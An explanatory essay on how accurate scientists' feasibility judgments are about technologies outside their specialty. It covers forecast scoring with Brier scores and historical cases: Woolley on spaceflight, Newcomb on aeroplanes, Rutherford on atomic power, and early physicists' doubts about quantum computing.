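# How reliable scientists' feasibility judgments are about technologies outside their specialty

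## What counts as a feasibility judgment and how its accuracy is measured

A feasibility judgment is a claim that a technology can or cannot be built, that it will or will not exist by some date, or that it will or will not be worth using. Governments, funders and journalists regularly ask scientists for such judgments, and the scientist who answers often does no research on the technology. Physicists have judged the feasibility of quantum computers, linguists that of machine translation, and scientists in nearly every field that of artificial intelligence. How far to trust these judgments is partly an empirical question, because they are predictions and many can eventually be checked against what happened. The first difficulty in checking them is working out what the scientist claimed.

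### Three claims that pass for one

"It can't be done" can mean that a law of nature or an unavoidable engineering limit rules a technology out. It can also mean only that nobody will have done it by 2040, which is also a claim about money, politics and the pace of engineering, or that the result won't be worth having, which depends on price, rival technologies and somebody's values. These claims can differ for the same technology, which may be possible but decades away, or achievable soon but not worth having.

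Richard Woolley, a solar astronomer who later became Britain's Astronomer Royal, is often cited as a scientist who misjudged the feasibility of spaceflight, but his case is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In 1936 he reviewed a book by the rocket enthusiast P. E. Cleator and worked through the physics of a trip to another planet. Even the best chemical fuel cannot lift its own mass out of the Earth's gravity. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, which helps, but Woolley still calculated that taking twenty tons to Venus and back would require a rocket of twenty million tons, and he dismissed the idea as "essentially unpractical". When he became Astronomer Royal in 1956, he told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". He doubted that "anybody will ever put up enough money", said that a Moon landing would cost as much as a major war, and thought we would learn more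 if astronomers spent the same sum on equipment.

Woolley was wrong that nobody would pay. The United States started paying within a few years and landed crews on the Moon six times. He was close on the price. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the programme's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. Daggett (2010), in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, puts the military cost of the Korean War, the most recent big war when Woolley spoke, at $30 billion in the prices of the time. The Second World War cost the United States $296 billion, so the accuracy of his estimate depends on which war counts as "major". People still disagree about whether the programme was worth the money. Sandle (2024), in *Send robots into space rather than people, says Britain's Astronomer Royal*, reported much the same preference from Martin Rees, a later holder of Woolley's office.

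Before Apollo, rocket engineers correctly judged that a trip to the Moon was possible but underestimated its cost. Time magazine reported their view that it needed only an all-out effort and $4 billion, which was less than a sixth of the eventual cost.

Mike Dworetsky of University College London defended Woolley in a 2004 letter, writing that Woolley's "only failure of vision" was to discount the possibility that a great power would spend on that scale for prestige. That seems a little generous given the 1936 review, but it fits the 1956 remarks well, since the mistake there was about politics.

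### Who is judging, and from how far away

A specialist is someone who does research on the technology being judged. Every other scientist is out-of-field. Some out-of-field scientists are also adjacent-field, meaning that their own work supplies part of the knowledge the question needs, such as an atomic physicist judging quantum computers or an astronomer judging interplanetary flight. That part may not be the one a claim depends on. Woolley understood gravity and orbits very well, but nothing in his training helped him judge what the US government would pay for after Sputnik. A rocket engineer's training wouldn't have helped either, so it is not obvious who the specialist was for that claim.

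Domain distance is how far a judge's expertise lies from the question. Researchers measure it in three ways, each with a defect.

The easiest way to measure expertise is to ask people to rate themselves. *Expert Status and Performance*, a 2011 study of expert workshops, compared self-ratings with what the other participants expected of each person. In three of the workshops, the correlations were 0.68, 0.68 and 0.85. The other participants' expectations also correlated with years of experience, at about 0.5. Self-ratings therefore largely reflect a person's standing among colleagues, which may or may not correlate with accuracy.

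Publication records can misrepresent how close someone's expertise is to a technology, although they look more objective. By this measure, a physicist who writes one paper attacking a technology is closer to it than an engineer who has spent a career building it inside a company and published nothing. Colleagues don't seem to rely on publications consistently either. In the same workshops, publication counts correlated with peer expectations at 0.59 in one group and −0.12 in another. Publications do carry some information, however. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, the 54 participants who had written at least one report or paper gave somewhat better calibrated answers than the 22 who had written none.

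Surveys mostly classify respondents by professional group (physicists against computer scientists, academics against industry) because this takes only one question, but the measure is coarse. The natural resource study found no clear difference in accuracy between people in government, universities and elsewhere. People in the same group can also differ in how far their specialty is from the subject they are judging. The cancer researchers in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* all belong to one profession, yet they were more optimistic about studies in their own area. They gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of their forecasts there, against 51% elsewhere. Their forecasts in their own area were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

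### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Probability judgments can be accurate in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a judge calls 70% likely should come true. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. A judge who knows that two in five projects succeed and gives every project a 40% chance is well calibrated, but those judgments don't help anyone choose between projects. A judge can also rank projects well while giving probabilities that are too high or too low, and some common measures miss this error. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that a measure based only on the ranking of forecasts ignores calibration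 completely.

The Brier score picks up both. For n forecasts, with $p_i$ the stated probability and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to every question earns exactly 0.25. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that forecasters like the score because stating the true probability gives the best expected result, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging. A forecast that differs from the true probability by 10 percentage points raises the score by 0.01 on average, and one that differs by 30 points raises it by 0.09.

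In an invented case, two judges answer the same five questions about whether some device will work by a set date. They lean the same way on every question, and both are wrong on question C.

| Question | Did it happen? | Cautious judge | Penalty | Confident judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| C | no | 70% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.9025 |
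| D | no | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| E | no | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.17 | | 0.1825 |

The confident judge does better on four questions out of five and still loses overall, because squaring makes one bold miss very expensive.

To see where the difference comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation, which comes down to adding and subtracting a square. Call each such group g. If a share $s_g$ of the forecasts falls in the group, all with stated probability $p_g$, a fraction $h_g$ of its events happened, and $h$ is the fraction that happened overall, then

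$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g s_g(p_g-h_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g s_g(h_g-h)^2 \;+\; h(1-h)$$

The first sum is calibration error, the second is discrimination (which lowers the score), and the last term depends only on the questions. Two of the five events happened, so the last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both judges. Both judges put A, B and C in a "likely" group, where two of the three happened, and D and E in an "unlikely" group, where neither did. Discrimination is therefore 0.1067 for both, and their scores differ only in calibration error, which is 0.0367 for the cautious judge and 0.0492 for the confident one. A third judge who said 40% for all five events would have no calibration error and no discrimination, and would score 0.24, worse than either.

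If C had gone the other way, the cautious judge would have scored 0.09 and the confident judge 0.0025, so the confident judge would have looked better. Five questions are too few to distinguish the two judges, and even several hundred may not be enough. In one of Hoessly's simulations, a forecaster who knew every true probability answered 300 questions and scored between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of the runs. A second forecaster, whose probabilities were off by random amounts of up to 20 percentage points, typically scored 0.179, which is within that range.

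Brier scores for specialists and outsiders are comparable only if both groups forecast the same questions, because the scores also depend on how uncertain the outcomes are. A forecaster who correctly gives a 10% chance to each of a set of long shots will average 0.09, while an equally good forecaster who correctly gives 50% to each of a set of toss-ups will average 0.25.

### Why famous wrong predictions give no error rate

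Few scientists have attached probabilities to their feasibility judgments. The surviving record is mostly collections of their blunders, and Woolley appears in most of those about space. His complaint about newspaper excitement and cost became a claim that spaceflight was impossible, sometimes credited to a different astronomer. In January 1956 Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, reported him as saying that all this *talk* of interplanetary travel was bilge. In May 1957 a review in the same magazine, *Going Up* (1957), counted Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, among the cranks who "hotly deny the possibility" of spaceflight. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Harold Spencer Jones* attributes "Space travel is bunk" to Spencer Jones, Woolley's predecessor, and dates it two weeks before Sputnik.

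Even if the quotations were all accurate, they would not give an error rate, because that also requires the total number of such claims. Suppose a book lists 50 scientists who wrongly said that something would not work. If scientists made 100 such claims in all, they were wrong half the time, but if they made 5,000, they were wrong 1% of the time. Nobody collects the correct claims, such as doubts about a perpetual motion machine or a miracle battery, because they are not worth quoting.

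Predictions that something will never happen make the bias worse. A single Moon landing refutes the claim that nobody will ever pay for one, but no event can confirm that claim, because a landing could still happen later. Every "never" prediction that has been settled was therefore wrong, regardless of how good the forecaster's judgment was. A prediction with a deadline, such as "not before 1980", avoids this problem because it can also be proved right.

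Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability or number of days ahead specified. A historian can make such a claim true or false by choosing how to read it, and someone compiling blunders will choose a reading that makes it false.

### What a systematic attempt ran into

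That weather forecast comes from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He found most existing arguments "purely anecdotal", with optimists listing successful forecasts and pessimists listing failed ones, so he looked for large collections of old forecasts that somebody had scored. He found very little, and the reasons he gave apply to almost any attempt to grade scientists' judgments about technology.

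Vague wording was one obstacle to checking the forecasts. The reviewer also could not check some precise forecasts because the necessary facts were unavailable. For example, a forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two available sources did not give figures for that year. Most forecasts either had no stated confidence level or used words like "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. The review recounts a story that, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the plan had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

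Even when forecasts are clearly worded and come with stated confidence, their success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can correctly forecast, for example, that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Difficulty can be judged against a baseline, such as a poll of educated non-experts taken at the time or a straight extrapolation of the trend, but the old forecasting exercises rarely included one. Most of them also gave forecasters little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran the best-known long-range studies never went back to check their own forecasts. When one forecasting method did outperform another, the studies were seldom designed in a way that could show why.

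Open Philanthropy also funded a new study that aimed to grade at least 400 old forecasts, but its grading method handled some of them badly. The graders read every forecast as "this will first happen in about year Y". In 1975, one forecaster correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, but the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas already existed in 1972. Another forecaster correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Collections of blunders leave out correct doubts like this one, and the study had no sensible way to score it.

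People can deal with vagueness by deciding in advance how a prediction will be judged. The review describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019. Since "convincing evidence" is a matter of opinion, the question named two people who would decide and three physicists to overrule them if they disagreed. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same precisely worded questions, also avoid most of the other problems, though their questions mostly cover months rather than decades.

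No such record exists for older technologies, so the evidence has to come from historical cases. The cases examined below are quantum computing, fusion, machine translation and deep learning, chosen because both specialists and outsiders published judgments about each over many years. They help show how feasibility judgments go wrong, and sometimes how they go right. But because these four cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often scientists err.

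## How scientists judge a technology outside their field, and where the judgment fails

When scientists judge a technology outside their field, they usually combine a principle they know well, specialists' reports, and the record of similar attempts. Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, used all three between 1901 and 1903 to argue that aeroplanes would never carry people over long distances. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after his second essay appeared. Because Newcomb published his reasoning at length, readers can find the step that failed.

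### What an outsider has to go on

Scientists can sometimes judge whether a technology is feasible using only a principle from their own field. They can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it, because conservation of energy holds for every design. But most principles rule out only certain designs, and an outsider often doesn't know what other designs are possible.

An impossibility argument of this weaker kind combines a general principle with one or more assumptions about design. It usually also includes some numbers, such as an engine's weight, that the author extrapolates from existing devices to one nobody has built. Arguments against quantum computers based on noise have the same parts, and so do arguments against neural networks based on theorems about the perceptron, an early neural network. An outsider may know the principle better than any specialist and still be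 wrong about the design or the numbers.

Specialists' reports can supply the numbers and show which designs people have tried. But specialists need funding and tend to publicise their successes, and an outsider may not know whose reports to read. Specialists' silence is even harder to interpret. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, built an enormous steam-driven aeroplane that briefly lifted off its rails in 1894. He stopped largely for lack of money, but Newcomb treated his failure to continue as evidence that nobody could solve the problem of landing safely.

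The record of similar attempts, or reference class, gives a starting estimate, but that estimate depends on which class is chosen. Enthusiasts for flight argued that the nineteenth century had produced the railway and the telegraph, so the twentieth would produce the flying machine. Newcomb put flight in a class with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before they proved it impossible. Flight fits both classes, but they give opposite estimates. Newcomb's class, things people have long sought and never found, also includes achievable goals that nobody has reached yet.

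Newcomb chose a better comparison for rainmaking. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain with explosives, and he compared this to raising the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite whenever a large ship had to leave. Moving enough moist air to water a dry region is a job on that scale. The sceptics were right that explosives would not work, and arranging the charges better would not have helped, whereas the aeroplane's success depended on how its parts were arranged.

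### Newcomb's case against the aeroplane

Newcomb began his argument with geometry in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901. He explained that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight, like its volume, by 8 but its wing area by only 4, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight. He made the same argument in an essay that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to 22 October 1903, and which also appears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

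Newcomb did not work out what this means for speed and power, but both follow from the modern equation for level flight, in which lift equals weight:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L$$

Here $W$ is the weight, $\rho$ the density of the air, $v$ the speed and $S$ the wing area. $C_L$, the lift coefficient, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, so it doesn't change in an exact enlargement flown at the same angle. If $W$ grows 8 times and $S$ grows 4 times, $v^2$ has to double, so the speed rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Drag stays a fixed fraction of lift, so it grows 8 times. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it rises by a factor of 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3.

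| Quantity | Factor when every length doubles |
|---|---|
| Wing area | 4 |
| Weight | 8 |
| Speed needed | 1.41 |
| Power needed | 11.3 |
| Engine power available, on Newcomb's estimate | between 4 and 8 |

Each doubling in size therefore cuts the ratio of available power to needed power to between 35% and 71% of its previous value. This handicap is real, but it doesn't set a maximum size by itself, because the limit also depends on how much power the small machine has to spare, which can only be found by measurement. A model with three times the power it needs could double in size once at 35%, or three times at 71%, and still fly.

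Newcomb had no such measurement. In 1901 he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Samuel Langley was also an astronomer, but he had spent years experimenting with wings. Five years before Newcomb's prediction, he had flown a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac.

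Newcomb wrongly assumed that the larger machine would be an enlarged copy of the smaller one, and he knew he was making that assumption. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could escape the law by changing the model, in effect combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and asked how anyone would combine their forces. Part of the answer was to stack the wings. The Wrights' aeroplane had two long, thin wings, one above the other, held rigid by struts and wires like the sides of a bridge. Octave Chanute, a railway and bridge engineer, had used the same bracing on a glider in 1896.

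Newcomb had looked for stiffness in the material. He wanted a metal so light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, yet as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tons but would be far too flexible. The Wrights got their stiffness from the way they arranged spruce, cloth and wire.

Newcomb's worry about landing also depended on the design. He pictured a flat plane ten feet square carrying a man at up to a few hundred feet a second, with no way to slow down before it fell. The man's weight alone would put a load of about a pound and a half on each square foot. The Wrights' machine carried much the same load per square foot, including the pilot and engine, but its larger, curved wings held it up at around 45 feet a second. Glider pilots had been landing on their feet for years. In *Chanute Experiments*, Chanute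 describes moving from models carrying bricks to full-sized machines once Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had shown that people could glide. Newcomb doesn't mention these flights in either of his essays.

Some of Newcomb's reasoning holds up. He warned that making the parts thinner to save weight would weaken them. Langley's full-sized machine, which was proportionally lighter than his model, broke up at launch in December 1903, although historians still argue about whether the launching gear was to blame. Newcomb also noticed that the scaling law gives airships an advantage, because their lift grows with volume, and in 1903 he thought they deserved more attention. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic from 1928, eleven years before a regular aeroplane service began.

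Newcomb's confidence is harder to defend. Even after conceding Bell's point, he said his case against practicable long-distance flight was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be. He had shown at most that one way of building large aeroplanes would run into problems. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" claim against him.

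### The same error inside the field

Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about his own subject, which he was as qualified as anyone to judge. He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and in 1932 two physicists in his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine".

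Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the experiments he knew. Each split lithium nucleus released many times more energy than the proton had carried in, but almost every proton missed, so accelerating them used far more energy than the hits released. No power station has ever worked that way. His mistake was to assume that every split needed its own accelerated particle. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked mostly on thermodynamics, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that cause further splits. He didn't yet know of an element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran a chain reaction in Chicago four years later.

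In a 1962 book, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of a failure of nerve, in which the judge has the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. He used Rutherford as an example of a failure of imagination, in which the vital fact is still undiscovered and the judge makes no allowance for it. These examples might suggest that outsiders lose their nerve and specialists lack imagination.

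Other cases don't fit. Auguste Comte, a philosopher, wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but about 25 years later physicists were determining it from starlight. Comte was an outsider, and his failure was one of imagination. Wilbur Wright was as much a specialist in flight as anyone alive, yet by his own later account he told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, which looks like a failure of nerve. So Clarke's distinction doesn't correspond to distance from the field. It is also little use in advance, because classifying an error requires knowing whether the decisive fact had already been discovered, and Newcomb thought that it had not. Clarke's law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, is about age, and it rests on the same kind of hand-picked errors.

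### Epistemic trespassing and its critics

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* that scientists should be much less confident when they judge questions outside their field. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges a question in another without the evidence, the skill, or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

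Ballantyne focuses mainly on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Feasibility questions are usually hybridized too. Whether an aeroplane could carry a person depended on aerodynamics, engine-building and structural engineering, so even a specialist in one of these could be judging matters outside their expertise.

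Suppose I know that a question needs another field's evidence, and I know that I don't have it. Then I know that I haven't formed my opinion in a reliable way, and I should hold it less confidently even if I can't find anything wrong with it. Ballantyne considers three ways to resist this conclusion:

- **The other field has nothing relevant to add.** This is fair enough for astrology, but an outsider is usually badly placed to know it.
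- **The outsider's own evidence settles the question.** If it did, Ballantyne replies, it would be odd for informed people to be still arguing. The perpetual motion machine is a real exception, and Newcomb thought that he had another.
- **The outsider's skills carry over.** Ballantyne looks to psychology here and finds that skills carry over best between similar tasks.

Two experiments suggest that scientists in adjacent fields keep some of their advantage over laypeople, though neither involved predicting anything about a technology. In the first, from 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with an air gun, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In the second, historians interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, and specialists in American history did better than other historians.

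Ballantyne suggests learning the other field, working with someone from it, or answering only the part of the question that belongs to one's own. He also allows conditional claims. An astronomer could reasonably claim, "If large aeroplanes have to be copies of small ones, they will be at a disadvantage", but Newcomb went wrong when he dropped the "if". Ballantyne doesn't say how much less confident an outsider should be, which would take a formal method of weighting opinions. His argument applies equally to outsiders who are sure that a technology *will* work.

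The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson thinks that judging across fields is justified more often than this. Fields overlap, and people in neighbouring ones often share enough concepts to assess each other's advice. In one of Watson's examples, an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the haematologist in charge rejects it because the patient can't get the nutrition that a transplant requires. It seems right that the haematologist doesn't need to be an oncologist to see the problem, but the example works because the haematologist knows something that the oncologist's recommendation left out. Newcomb, by contrast, had left out things that the glider builders knew.

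In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to decide which people are trespassing on a field. He points out that communities of experts mostly choose their own members, so a group can claim a subject by vouching for one another without knowing much about it. He calls this epistemic squatting, and his examples include string theorists who repeatedly promised that their theory would become testable. The worry applies to new technologies too, because people who don't believe in a technology are unlikely to make a career of it.

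Smith also thinks outsiders help because they bring new ideas, compete with incumbents and feel less pressure to agree. He cites a study in which business researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. The study is evidence about inventing things, which is a different skill from estimating whether they will work. An outsider may be well suited to finding a design that an impossibility argument doesn't cover and still be a poor judge of the odds. Smith also hand-picked successes for his individual examples, such as the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics, much as Ballantyne hand-picked failures.

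### Whether people notice what they don't know

Ballantyne's advice is useful only to people who can tell when they don't know enough. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested a similar ability by asking people about things that don't exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their knowledge of personal finance and then of 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

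When the researchers warned another group of 49 people that some terms would be fake, the pattern remained, which suggests that people weren't simply showing off. In a further experiment, they randomly assigned participants to an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable afterwards and were more likely to say they knew of places the researchers had made up, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Feeling like an expert therefore seems to cause some of the overclaiming.

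These experiments are only limited evidence about how scientists judge technologies. Recognising a term is much simpler than judging whether a machine will work, and the researchers did not select participants for scientific expertise. Participants also overclaimed mainly in the domains where they felt expert. Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* gives the example of someone who feels expert about computers but not about Renaissance art, and who overclaims only about computers. This counts against the popular idea that physicists' confidence in their own field extends to every other subject. The risk may be greater for scientists in adjacent fields, who can easily feel that the question falls within their expertise.

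Academics claim little knowledge of other disciplines, at least when answering a questionnaire. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, surveyed 380 Swedish academics in history, medicine, physics and psychology. On average, they estimated that they knew 26–30% of everything there is to know in their own discipline and 8–12% in the other three. First-year students gave similar ratings for the other disciplines, at 9–10%. The study didn't test whether the ratings were accurate, and scientists may be less modest when speaking to journalists.

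*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that true experts claim false knowledge less often, while people who merely see themselves as experts do so more often. But experts don't always know the limits of their knowledge. Han and Dunning tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. The experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall, but at least as confident in their wrong answers. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *the overconfidence game*, the experts could have been less overconfident simply because they got more answers right.

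A little knowledge of a subject may make people overstate what they know more than having none would. *Learning More Than You Can Know* found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms than students in a control class did. The same effect appeared in a psychology and law class, and it was still there two years later. A scientist who reads a few review articles before judging the feasibility of a technology outside their field is in much the same position as those students.

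## Objections to quantum computing from physicists and mathematicians

The physicists who doubted quantum computers in the mid-1990s knew the relevant physics well. Some had spent their careers studying the effects that make these machines hard to build, and two ran experiments that enthusiasts saw as first steps towards one. If scientists in adjacent fields can judge a technology's feasibility well, these physicists should have been able to judge this one.

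An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition, and describing N qubits takes $2^N$ numbers, called amplitudes. A quantum computer applies a sequence of operations, or gates, that make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how to factor large numbers this way. The work grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, much more slowly than with the known methods for ordinary computers. The RSA encryption system is safe only while factoring stays hard. But noise such as stray heat or light disturbs the amplitudes, a process called decoherence, and the disturbance builds up over a long calculation.

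### The case against, 1994 to 1996

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, had worked for decades on the physical limits of computing. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he complained that proponents had written down an ideal equation for the machine but described no apparatus, and hadn't asked what would happen if the real device departed slightly from the equation. He also worried that errors would build up. An ordinary computer repeatedly restores slightly degraded signals to a clean 0 or 1, so small errors don't accumulate. A quantum computer's amplitudes vary continuously, and there seemed to be no clean value to restore them to. Landauer suggested that papers on quantum computing carry a disclaimer warning that the proposal did not account for every source of noise and manufacturing error and "probably will not work" (reprinted in *Quantum information is exciting and important*,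 Physics Today, 2021).

Most of Landauer's 1994 paper describes mistakes about the limits of computers, including his own. In the 1950s, physicists considered it established that every logic step must waste a minimum amount of energy. When his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in the early 1970s, Landauer took months to believe it. He also criticised physicists who had analysed one way of making a measurement and assumed that no other way could use less energy. His familiarity with such errors may be why he wrote only "probably".

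William Unruh, a theorist in a cosmology programme at the University of British Columbia, calculated how fast decoherence would set in. Unruh, in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1994), modelled a memory of L qubits, each in contact with its own source of heat. If J is the share of its coherence that one qubit keeps, the chance that the whole superposition survives is

$$P = \left(\frac{1+J}{2}\right)^{L}$$

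With J at 99% and a thousand qubits, that chance is below 1%. Better insulation raises J, but Unruh found that it helps much less once a calculation lasts longer than a certain time, which depends on the temperature. Factoring a 1000-bit number would take at least a million steps, and at one degree above absolute zero, a computer would have to run at the frequency of visible light to finish them in that time. He called this a "(weak) limit", and his own equations show that it disappears for some kinds of contact with the surroundings. He also showed that if the calculation were repeated until a run survived, the number of repeats would grow exponentially. He didn't consider correcting errors during the calculation, which nobody yet knew how to do.

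Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, physicists in Paris, worked even closer to the hardware, experimenting on single atoms and photons in cavities. In *Quantum Computing*, an August 1996 article in Physics Today, they predicted that large-scale calculations would "remain an impossible dream for the foreseeable future". They based this on R, the ratio of the time a qubit keeps its state to the time one gate takes. Without error correction, R has to be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring even a four-bit number would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R would have to be 400,000. The required R grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so a 400-bit number would need an R a million times larger, or $4 \times 10^{11}$. With gates that took a tenth of a millisecond, as in the best ion-trap experiment of the day, each qubit would have to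 keep its state for about a year.

Engineers also could not simply speed up the gates. In an ion trap, a laser performs the gate, and a stronger laser works faster but is more likely to knock the ion into the wrong state. Haroche and Raimond calculated that R could not go much above 3 million for any gate of this type, which is enough for the four-bit number and little more. They knew that theorists had begun proposing error-correcting codes, but thought these would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates unless somebody discovered new physics. They also used a reference class, recalling the high hopes people once had for optical computers and for computers made of Josephson junctions, the superconducting components from which Google now builds its qubits.

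Specialists did not dispute this kind of arithmetic. In *Quantum Computers, Factoring, and Decoherence* (1995), Shor himself and three co-authors had worked out how decoherence limits the size of the numbers a quantum computer can factor. The disagreement was over whether anyone could remove errors faster than they occurred.

### Error correction and the threshold theorem

Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995, and Andrew Steane, a physicist at Oxford, published another in 1996. A simplified version spreads one qubit over three, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits match and whether the second and third match. The two results identify any single flipped qubit but don't reveal whether the encoded value is 0 or 1, so the superposition survives the check. If a qubit has drifted only slightly, the check forces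 it either back to where it was or all the way to a flip, which the machine can undo. The check thus provides the clean value that Landauer thought was missing. Working codes need more than three qubits because they also have to correct errors in phase, the relation between the 0 and 1 parts of a superposition.

The checks are themselves made of faulty gates, as Haroche and Raimond pointed out, so correction could add more errors than it removes. Whether it does depends on the error rate. Suppose a code repairs any single error in a block of qubits, so that the block fails only when two errors coincide. If p is the chance of an error at each step and c is the number of pairs of places where two errors would do harm, the block fails with probability of about $cp^2$. That is an improvement on p whenever p is below $1/c$, which is the threshold, $p_{th}$. The block can then serve as a single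 qubit in a larger block of the same design, and so on. After k levels the error rate is

$$p_k = p_{th}\left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{2^k}$$

If the error rate p starts at a tenth of the threshold, one level of error correction brings it to a hundredth of the threshold, two levels to a ten-thousandth and three to a hundred-millionth. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by a fixed amount, so the number of qubits grows much more slowly than the error rate falls. On this basis, Aharonov and Ben-Or proved in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error* (1996) that a quantum computer with an error rate below some constant can run for any length of time. Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek found the same result independently. Laflamme and Zurek were among Shor's co-authors on the 1995 paper about the limits set by decoherence.

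The result, known as the threshold theorem, removed the objection that errors would accumulate. R only had to exceed a fixed value, however long the calculation was. Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built the ion-trap gate, made this point in a November 1996 letter to Physics Today, printed under the heading *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. Shor had told them that the value was probably between $10^4$ and $10^8$. Their own gate had an R of about 10, but they had put only enough effort into the apparatus to show the effect, and they called the remaining problems "technical, not fundamental".

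Haroche and Raimond were not persuaded. They replied that error-correcting codes would add detection errors and greatly burden experiments that were already very hard. They thought time would settle the matter, perhaps within a decade. Haroche and Wineland later shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments on single quantum systems, so a difference in laboratory expertise doesn't explain the disagreement.

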